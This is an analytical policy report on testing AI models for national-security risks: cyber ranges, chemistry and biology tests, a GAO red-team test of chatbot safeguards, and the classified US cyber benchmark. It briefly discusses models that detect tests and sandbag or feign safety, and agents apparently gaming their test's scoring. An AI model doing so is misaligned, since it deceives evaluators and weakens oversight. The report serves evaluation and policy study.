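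A model's score on an undefended range is still useful, because many real networks are small and weakly defended. However, the range cannot separate the best models once they all finish it, and a score near 100% would not show how likely they are to succeed against a well-run bank. In April, UK AISI promised ranges with active monitoring and incident response, but as of July it still described its ranges as lacking defenders and penalties for triggering alerts.

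Defenders would also make the test harder to interpret. If a model failed against a particular monitoring program, evaluators would have to work out whether the model lacked skill or the program was good. They would probably need to run the model many times against each of several kinds of defence.

### Comparing a model with human experts

UK AISI also estimates how long an expert would take to complete each task in a set of shorter cyber tests, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024.

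The unit is easy for ministers to understand, but the measurements behind it are less solid. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the institute has few human timings for those. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could not measure the upper limit of its abilities. However, the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, so the trend up to February doesn't depend on a single result.

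When measuring the horizon, the institute also deliberately restricts models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit on the range, and a simple agent program. Without the token cap, models succeed so often that a horizon can't be calculated. The cap makes models from different years comparable, but the resulting horizon understates what a well-funded attacker could get from them.

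### When a low score misleads

A high score on the range is fairly good evidence that the model has the skill, since it is unlikely to steal the database by chance. But a low score may only reflect weak elicitation, such as too few tokens, poor tools or unclear instructions. Mythos was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so a higher limit might have produced more than three completions in April. Refusals can also lower a score, unless the developer has supplied a version with weaker safeguards.

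Even if a model fails all ten attempts at an attack, the Wilson interval for its success rate reaches up to 28%. An evaluator who reports only that "the model could not complete the attack" may therefore reassure readers far more than ten failures justify.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. A simulated company has no gossip in its email and no employees logging on in the morning, and the hidden text often has a recognisable format. A model that learned such clues during training might hold back on a test of dangerous skills and look weaker than it is. On a test of safeguards, it might refuse more carefully than it does with customers and look safer than it is. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have had a related interest in how their test was scoring them.

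Evaluators can make scenarios more realistic, search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. If the developer allows it, they can also briefly retrain the model on similar tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. None of these checks can prove that a model has shown its full ability.

### Questions a model may have seen

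A high score on a set of questions may overstate what a model knows. If the questions and answers are online, the model may have memorized them during training. It can then score well on the test but badly on new questions about the same subject.

DualChem, Scale AI's set of chemistry questions, is designed to avoid this. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the questions had to be new to models and that Scale keeps the data out of circulation. The project grew out of a research agreement between Scale and the US centre, announced in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. The questions cover designing molecules, making them and handling information. Earlier tests mostly contained openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses questions that could come from either a legitimate chemist or someone planning to poison people.

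With 600 questions, chance affects the scores much less than it does on the cyber range. An accuracy of 67% has a confidence interval of about 63–71%, so the best models do outperform the typical one, which scores 50%. The security implications of either figure are harder to judge, because the results Scale gave FedScoop compare models only with each other and include no score for a trained chemist or a novice with a search engine. If the novice could reach 60%, a model at 67% would add little.

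That interval also covers only one kind of uncertainty. In guidance published in February 2026, NIST distinguished accuracy on a fixed list of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, according to Jamison's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). A security agency cares about the second, because a poisoner's questions won't be limited to the 600 on the list. NIST recommends statistical models that estimate how hard each question is as well as how good each AI model is. These give a score on 600 similar questions a wider margin of error, which better reflects the uncertainty.

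Other developers still use public sets. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer assesses its own model, uses WMDP-Chem, the multiple-choice chemistry section of a public test of hazardous knowledge. For each question, the software records the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. This method takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but it doesn't show whether the model would write out a usable answer for someone who asked. The developer acknowledges that higher accuracy "does not, by itself, demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability".

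In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation program, a closed environment in which it tests models on data that their developers cannot see, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Laboratories can submit original data sets to learn how leading models perform on them, and developers can submit models to learn how they compare with others. NIST promises to keep the data out of any model's training.

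The first tasks are for models that handle images as well as text, and they come from quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme therefore doesn't yet test for weapons risks, though the same arrangement would suit such a test. One drawback is that outside chemists can't read the questions and report errors, as they can with a public test, so NIST or whoever supplies the data has to find them.

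### Novices in a laboratory

A person can answer a biology question correctly and still be unable to grow cells without contaminating them. Hong and colleagues measured this gap between knowledge and practical skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Most of the few earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants.

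Researchers recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to work with language models or with the internet alone. In the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together served as a proxy for reconstructing a virus from its genetic code. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded. These precautions matter because a researcher who knows the results can easily find some measure on which the model seems to help.

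The main measure was whether a participant completed the whole sequence. In the group with access to models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without. On the face of it, access to a model made no difference.

However, so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. The Wilson intervals are about 2–13% with a model and 3–14% without, so models could have doubled or halved the success rate. Models may have helped with individual tasks. On growing cells, 69% of the group with models succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Across the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

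The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, when the models were better and more people had practice using them. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might need help with only one difficult step. Researchers could repeat the trial with current models, but developers would have released another generation by the time the researchers had recruited novices, booked a laboratory and waited for the cells to grow.

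### Trying to get past the safeguards

Unlike the tests described so far, which all measure what a model can do, a safeguard test measures what an ordinary user can get from it. Evaluators therefore leave the safeguards on and try to get around them.

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, published such a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its staff had posed as ordinary customers that spring, without telling the companies. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the staff randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a bomb and the other two to one about attacking the electricity grid.

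All four chatbots refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators still got usable information from each within 12 hours. Experts who reviewed the results said the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The GAO called the plans largely viable. It did not disclose its prompts or which chatbot produced each result.

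One success per chatbot is enough to show that someone can get past these safeguards, and no confidence interval is needed. The test cannot support much beyond that. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the products, which it also tested on different scenarios. Some of the output was wrong. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date on which the expected event was not taking place.

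A more serious problem is that the GAO never asked a similar team to plan the same attacks with only a library and a search engine, so nobody knows how much the chatbots helped. When Anthropic raised this objection, the GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. The GAO's investigators had also put the plans together themselves, using outside sources and their own experience along with the chatbots' answers. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently distinguish among the three.

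The companies said their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers, but no independent party has checked this. Rerunning old prompts is also an easy test to pass, because a real attacker would reword a request after a refusal.

GAO official Kevin Walsh said that one company had classed the responses to more than 300 prompts as roughly one-third harmless answers, one-third refusals and one-third redirections towards something safer. The company presumably meant this to show that its safeguards worked, but Walsh replied that the investigators "got the nefarious information" anyway. Both points can be true, because a safeguard that stops most requests will discourage a casual user but do little against someone who can spend 12 hours trying.

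### From a result to a judgement

Whether a result is judged alarming depends largely on the baseline. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, measure a non-expert's uplift against public tools alone. Beam's developer instead used a comparable open model as a baseline, and rated the biological risk as "Limited" partly because an uplift trial and an outside evaluation had shown no gain over that model.

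Comparing a new model with its rivals makes sense when deciding whether to release it, because holding it back achieves little if an attacker can already download something equally good. But this method can miss a slow rise in danger. Suppose that officials worry only about a rise of at least five percentage points in a novice's chance of success, and that each of ten successive models adds two. No model reaches that threshold when compared with the one before, yet together they add twenty points. Evaluators can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as a novice with the search tools of 2022.

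When officials set a threshold in advance, like the classified one for cyber capability in the United States, they can't change it after seeing the score. Choosing the threshold still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide that one score is acceptable and a slightly higher one is not.

The written report should state the exact version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, the tools, the token budget and the number of runs, so that readers can tell how hard the evaluators tried. UK AISI publishes most of this for its ranges. It discloses, for example, that it ran GPT-4o only up to 10 million tokens, so that model's result is not directly comparable with Mythos's at 100 million. The version matters just as much, because the three completions in April and the six in May came from different versions of a model with the same name.

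Slow publication also limits how a report can be used. Cyber results can be ready within days of a model's announcement, as they were for Mythos, but Hong and colleagues published their results about half a year after their novices had left the laboratory. The GAO finished its report on 16 October and released it on 18 November. By then, OpenAI had replaced the model that GAO investigators had tested in the spring.

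## The classified US test for cyber capability

In the summer of 2026 the United States set up a test of AI models' hacking skills. Officials keep its tasks and threshold secret, and they have not published the rules under which companies submit models. The test was set up under section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order is public and appears in full in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, a model above the threshold is a *covered frontier model*.

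### Who designs the test and who decides

Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability with a threshold and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could bring in their models. Three departments share the design work and must consult three other offices. The Director of the NSA makes the final decision and must consult a slightly different group.

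| Official | Designing the test and the framework | Final determination |
|---|---|---|
| Director of the NSA, for the Defense Department | Designs | Decides |
| Director of CISA, for the Department of Homeland Security | Designs | Gives advice |
| Secretary of the Treasury | Designs | No stated role |
| National Cyber Director, for the White House chief of staff | Gives advice | Gives advice |
| The president's assistant for science and technology | Gives advice | Gives advice |
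| Director of NIST, for the Secretary of Commerce | Gives advice | No stated role |

NIST, which houses the US centre, therefore has a say in how the benchmark works but no stated role after a model receives its result. It is also surprising that the Treasury helps design the benchmark, since hacking is not its specialty. The order doesn't explain the Treasury's inclusion, but the alarm over banks in April is a likely reason.

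The sentence that gives the Director this power is loosely written. It follows an instruction to "determine the threshold" for covered models, and assigns "such a determination" to the Director. Read strictly, it only has the Director set the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, reads it as also having the Director decide whether a given model has crossed the threshold, and most commentators agree. The process would hardly work otherwise, because someone has to apply the threshold and the order names nobody else.

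On that reading, testers run the model on the benchmark and compare its score with the threshold, and the Director consults the other officials before deciding. The text does not specify whether a high score alone determines the decision or whether the Director can also consider other factors, such as how easily an attacker could use the capability. It sets no deadline for the decision and provides no way to appeal it.

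### What the framework offers developers

A developer can use the framework to ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for a limited time. The developer can also help choose the *trusted partners*, the organisations that will receive the model before everyone else, mainly to strengthen their defences. The order requires "appropriate" protection for the developer's secrets while the government has access. But under a closing clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer worried about leaks would have to rely on a separate agreement or other laws.

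Designating a model is supposed to help defenders get it as well as warn officials about it. The order directs CISA to help federal agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get covered frontier models where appropriate, and gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples.

The order gives little guidance on choosing trusted partners. The developer and the government "collaborate" on the selection, but there are no criteria and no rule for settling a disagreement like the one over access to Mythos in April. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) provides some evidence of the practice, from an index of withheld records that the government produced for a lawsuit. Between 25 June and 17 September, 28 emails and letters went to AI laboratories, identifying partners cleared for early access to a covered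 model. The names came from confidential customer lists that the Office of the National Cyber Director had received. If officials have no other source of names, a water company that buys from none of the leading laboratories is unlikely to become a partner, even if it badly needs the help.

Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but the government keeps its powers under other laws. In June, for example, the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market for a time, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Developers will consider this when deciding whether to volunteer.

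### One model from first test to release

Under the order, the government gets access up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first trusted partner. Many reports get this timing wrong. Forlini's article says the access comes up to 30 days before public release. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP report in The Standard, makes the same mistake and also drops the words "up to".

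The difference can amount to weeks, as an imaginary model called Heron shows.

| Date | Event | Part of section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | In-house tests suggest that Heron writes exploits unusually well; the developer asks whether it is covered | (b)(i) |
| 25 January | The Director of the NSA finds that Heron is covered | (a) |
| 1 February | Government testers get access | (b)(ii) |
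| February | The developer and officials agree on 40 trusted partners | (b)(iii) |
| 3 March | The partners receive Heron | (b)(iii) |
| 14 April | The developer releases Heron to the public | None; the developer decides |

The testers start 30 days before the partners and 72 days before the public. If the 30-day period were counted back from public release instead, they would start on 15 March, 12 days after the banks and power companies had received the model. For a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not plan to release generally, the period would never have begun.

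The example also shows gaps in the order. The order sets no time limit on the stage that ran from 11 to 25 January, so it could take two days or two months. Testers can hardly measure Heron without using it, but the 30-day access applies only to models that are already covered, so the earlier testing needs its own terms. Thirty days is a maximum, and a developer in a hurry could offer ten. The order doesn't specify whether the government keeps its access after 3 March, or require the developer to wait if the testers are alarmed by what they find. If the Director had found on 25 January that Heron was not covered, the model would have left the process, though the US centre could still have tested it for biological risks under a separate agreement.

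The two ways of counting may differ less in practice. In August officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, Axios reported. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results because the model is close to what customers will get. But testing that late leaves less time to fix any problems, and perhaps little time for trusted partners to work with the model before the public can.

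### The signing that Trump called off

In early May the White House was considering a wider role for the government. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that an order might give officials a formal role in vetting all new models. A working group of executives and officials would have designed the process. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them, which is close to what Trump eventually signed. White House staff had already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans.

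Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a revised version in private 12 days later. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences between the texts. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days of access before release to trusted partners, while some people in the industry had pushed for 14. The signed order routes NIST's advice through the Secretary of Commerce, whereas the draft had gone directly to NIST's director.

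BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the document but lost the argument over it, because Trump then signed practically the same one. Companies with an interest in such rules pay BGR, but its comparison is specific, and Mondaq also reports the cut from 90 days to 30. That cut matters a good deal to a developer. If Heron's testers had taken a full 90 days from 1 February, its partners would have waited until 2 May, and the developer would have had to postpone the public release or release the model to the public before its partners got it.

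The calendar suggests that officials still had to settle questions of legal authority. According to Bot Mutiny, the index lists a draft order dated 24 May, three days after the abandoned signing, that includes a discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, about authorities. Joe Allen of Protect Democracy, the campaign group that brought the lawsuit, claims that the review process has no legal authority of any kind (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). That seems too strong for a voluntary scheme, since a president can probably invite companies to cooperate without a new statute. Forcing them would require one, or an existing power such as export control.

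### The unpublished framework

The index describes the finished framework as a seven-page Word document dated 31 July, a day before the deadline. In July the National Cyber Director's office reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House moves toward voluntary AI model review framework* (2026). On 4 August officials presented the framework at the White House to a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the leading companies had not seen the details before that meeting. Both accounts may be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text.

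The reviews began before the framework was ready. The first message about trusted partners dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, according to Forlini, and Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Semafor expected the framework to mirror these reviews, so the framework may have mostly formalized an existing practice.

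Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from people who attended the August meetings and spoke to reporters. They told Axios that it covers models that are closed-source (the developer doesn't release the parameters), state of the art, and a risk to national security, but doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. It would probably exclude many companies with less advanced systems. Semafor cites a similar report in *Politico* that the reviews would focus on US developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software.

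These conditions narrow the order considerably. The order makes no exception for open-weight models, and its threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of whether a better one exists. Under the reported framework, a model that is excellent at hacking but slightly behind the leaders might escape review, and any open-weight model would, however capable. The exclusion of open-weight models may not last, since officials told companies that they were considering adding them, according to the Daily Signal's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Even then, Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the arrangement depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces".

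During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Such care is reasonable because, as the Congressional Research Service warned in July in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", without saying whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, thought this seemed to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework would briefly restrict the internal use of unreleased models, which no other American arrangement is known to do. If the limit applies to government employees instead, it is an ordinary precaution against leaks.

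At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The White House had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Protect Democracy requested the testing framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued on 1 September. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the group wanted the unclassified parts by the end of September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information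 on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter dated 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government was entitled to withhold them.

It withheld the framework partly under the Act's first exemption, which protects information classified for national security. Yet the order calls for a classified benchmark and doesn't mention classifying the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official, asked about this in the summer, replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Either officials classified some or all of the framework later, or the official was speaking imprecisely.

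### What secrecy protects

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

The reasons for secrecy are strongest for the test's tasks. A developer who knew them could train a model to pass and advertise the score, or train it to fail and avoid the review. Deliberate failure is the bigger worry, since developers of covered models face scrutiny and possibly delay. Hickok, who is otherwise critical of the order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. The tasks might also contain software flaws that the NSA has found for its own operations and never disclosed, and publishing the tasks would reveal them.

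Detailed results need protection too. An attacker who read that a model can defeat one make of firewall but not another would know where to try it. Stating only that the model is covered would reveal far less, although thieves would still learn that the model is worth stealing.

Publishing the threshold alone would do limited harm. If officials announced that a model is covered when it solves 60% of the secret tasks, a developer without those tasks could not measure its own model against them. The danger would come from repeated submissions, because a developer who learned each version's score could work out how much skill to hide. Officials could prevent this by limiting submissions or by reporting only whether a model had reached the threshold.

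The government's stated concern about naming the trusted partners is commercial confidentiality, since the names come from customer lists. A list of partners would also show thieves where to look for the model. But Anthropic published the names of its launch partners for Mythos Preview, so at least some large companies don't mind being named.

The framework's rules are the hardest part to justify hiding. According to the Daily Signal, officials and others have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document is still changing. But governments often publish rules that they later revise. The UK's AI Security Institute also publishes its methods, but not the simulated networks, and its tests remain useful. The White House has been more open about the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI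 accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House published deadlines for the signatories, including one to hire an external auditor by the end of the month.

### What secrecy costs

The main drawback of classifying the test is that outsiders cannot find mistakes in it. Weak elicitation could make a dangerous model look harmless, and a faulty task could make a harmless model look dangerous. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* adds that outsiders may suspect favouritism when the government approves a model and may have similar doubts when it judges one unsafe, and that independent scholars cannot check the process. Such suspicions are understandable given the Pentagon's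 dispute with Anthropic.

The Director of the NSA also sets the threshold and judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch errors. The agency also has an interest in the outcome, because its deputy director wants all the models and a lower threshold would bring in more of them. Developers can limit this by not taking part, but only if they can bear the consequences of annoying the government.

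Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that companies that weren't invited to the August meetings will not opt in because they know too little about the terms. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that even a participating developer may not know beforehand whether its model is covered, and that foreign developers may hesitate to give a model to an American signals intelligence agency. It also expects that voluntary rules could become a standard that companies are blamed for ignoring. Stan (2026) observes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, three of which also edited the draft.

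Section 3 gives officials a say in which customers get a powerful model first, but it does not let the executive branch choose which companies can release their products, as Allen writes that it now does. Early access still matters, because a bank that gets a tool for finding flaws six weeks after its rival is at a disadvantage. The lack of public criteria for trusted partners is therefore a more serious fault than the secrecy of the benchmark.

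### Outside assessors and public criteria

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed two fixes that would keep the benchmark classified. One would use assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term technical work for the government under special contracts. The federation suggested MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and two others. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do in FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use.

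These centres have secure buildings and staff who know the field. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would judge. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so a centre that told the agency its threshold was wrong would be criticising part of its main customer. The proposal therefore protects well against pressure from companies but less well against pressure from the government, and the public would still have to take the result on trust.

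The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money, but says this is manageable because the centres already have contracts and facilities. That is plausible for the money, but time is scarcer. If the assessors needed ten of Heron's 30 days to repeat the main tests, the agencies would have to share the model with them or finish their own work in 20. More people would also have access to an unreleased model, which increases the risk of a leak. A less demanding option would be for the centres to check the benchmark itself once or twice a year, using models already on the market. They could look for faulty tasks and token budgets that are too small without using any of the 30 days, but they would not catch a mistake in the testing of a particular model.

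The other fix would be for NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on function, such as running part of the power grid or maintaining software that millions of people use. This would cost little and would not reveal customers' names. Organisations could tell whether they qualified, and could complain if they met the criteria but were still denied access. Officials would need some room for exceptions, because the only person who can fix an important piece of free software may be a volunteer with no company, security staff or contract with an AI laboratory.

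## How security and civilian agencies divide the work

Testing AI for national security requires cooperation between organisations with different strengths. A civilian testing unit can hire researchers who would not join an intelligence agency, work daily with a company's engineers and publish what it learns. Security agencies hold classified information and have bigger budgets and more authority within government.

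Suppose testers at the US centre find that an unreleased model can write a working exploit for a controller used in water-treatment plants. They can repeat the test and show the developer the result that afternoon, but they don't know whether a hostile state is already inside those plants or whether the NSA is using the same flaw abroad. The NSA may know both, but it rarely explains itself in public, and a company might hesitate to give it a model. CISA has links to the water companies, but the plants stay exposed if the three agencies don't share what they know.

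In October 2024, the United States began dividing this work between security and civilian agencies by subject, then put security officials in the lead in June 2026. The United Kingdom has kept a civilian institute in the lead and tied it closely to the security agencies.

### One contact point and several specialists

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to government. NSM-25 therefore assigned tasks to agencies but left companies free to refuse testing.

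Under the memorandum, the US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, was the main point of contact for developers willing to have their models tested. It led unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The NSA was to build classified tests of how much a model could help with hacking. The Energy Department, mostly through the NNSA, led both classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological risks. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute had to plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks together, because no single agency was in charge of them.

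Companies had a single point of contact, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, while questions about nuclear weapons still went to nuclear experts. The agencies worked together through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the institute set up in November 2024 and chaired. The other members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. They were to share experts and equipment, develop tests together and run joint exercises.

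The agencies needed such a group because some dangers involve more than one field. For example, a model might be good at breaking into the ordering system of a company that sells synthetic DNA. A cyber specialist might record an ordinary break-in, and a biologist who had seen only the model's answers about pathogens might record nothing. They would probably need to work together to notice that the model could help someone evade the checks on who may buy dangerous sequences.

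It is hard to judge how well this division worked. NSM-25 was in force for about 19 months, but Biden left office 88 days after signing it, before the new tests from the NSA and the Energy Department were due. The centre went on evaluating models under Trump, but neither the companies nor the other agencies had to act on its findings.

That weakness showed in 2026, when the White House responded to Anthropic's Mythos. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites a *Politico* list of seven officials who weighed in. Two came from the Commerce Department, but neither worked at CAISI. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

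### Security officials take over

On 5 June 2026, three days after the order that created the classified cyber test, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25. In its fact sheet, the White House called NSM-25 outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

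NSPM-11 mostly concerns AI that the armed forces and intelligence services will use themselves, but it also covers testing. The Secretary of War (acting through the Director of the NSA) and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review these methods, and officials may classify them. The Defense and Energy Departments, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence must also form partnerships with willing companies, which can include sharing intelligence on threats, vetting staff and holding joint exercises in attacking AI systems. The Director of National Intelligence must prioritise intelligence on foreign AI, which the centre also covers.

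Trump addressed the memorandum to 15 officials, not including the commerce secretary, and the text mentions neither the centre nor the TRAINS Taskforce. These omissions may mean little, because a memorandum about military and intelligence systems has less need of a standards institute, and the order of 2 June gives NIST a say in designing the cyber test. But under NSM-25, the centre had a president's authority to act as the companies' contact. After June, that role rested mainly on the commerce secretary's directives and the agreements with developers.

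Security officials also gained more say over the rules for using AI. NSPM-11 directed the interagency Committee on National Security Systems and the director of the White House budget office to write a governance policy for national security systems by 3 September.

### The halt to public reports

About a week after Trump signed the June order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times. The centre kept testing models and working with other agencies.

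The *Journal* described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had both wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they believed the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, and they resented Cairncross' growing influence over it.

There was a reasonable case for pausing the centre's public reports while officials were still choosing a secret threshold for cyber capability. A report might have contradicted their verdict on a model or hinted at what the secret test measured. Officials finished the framework for the cyber test on 31 July, and members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November, the centre was still not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

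Some work still became public. The centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released after the halt began, is publicly known, and Scale AI published the DualChem test it had developed with the centre in October. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST, the centre's parent institute, opened its new evaluation programme in late July. NIST could evidently still work in public on less sensitive subjects.

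The halt in publication mainly hurts people outside the agreements, because developers can still learn their own results from the centre. A bank choosing a model loses an independent assessment, and outside researchers can no longer check the method for mistakes. Analysts told the *Journal* that such sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

OpenAI sided with the centre. That June it called for the centre to get more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's sophisticated testing and its relationships with leading companies. This is some evidence that OpenAI trusts the centre, but a developer also has a selfish reason to prefer being tested by a small unit that cannot delay a release, because security officials might delay one. Trump's adviser David Sacks worried instead that overzealous testing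 would slow deployment, whoever ran it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Hindustan Times names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles competition and consumer protection; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Bessent as members.

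The four leaders are evenly split between security and civilian officials. However, neither civilian runs an organisation that specialises in testing frontier models, and none of the four represents the centre's parent department. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and Michael show the administration framing model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. He thought this overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's presence partly addresses consumer protection, but privacy and civil rights have no obvious advocate among the leaders.

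The Force's 120-day report to the president is due around the start of February 2027. It must cover risks, standards for advanced models, and the possible harm from too much regulation. Setting standards is one of the centre's jobs, so the report could determine how much of that work the centre keeps.

Clayton expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. But those two bodies have leverage in their dialogue with financial firms because the law lets them inspect and punish the firms. The Force is a coordinating group with no such powers over developers.

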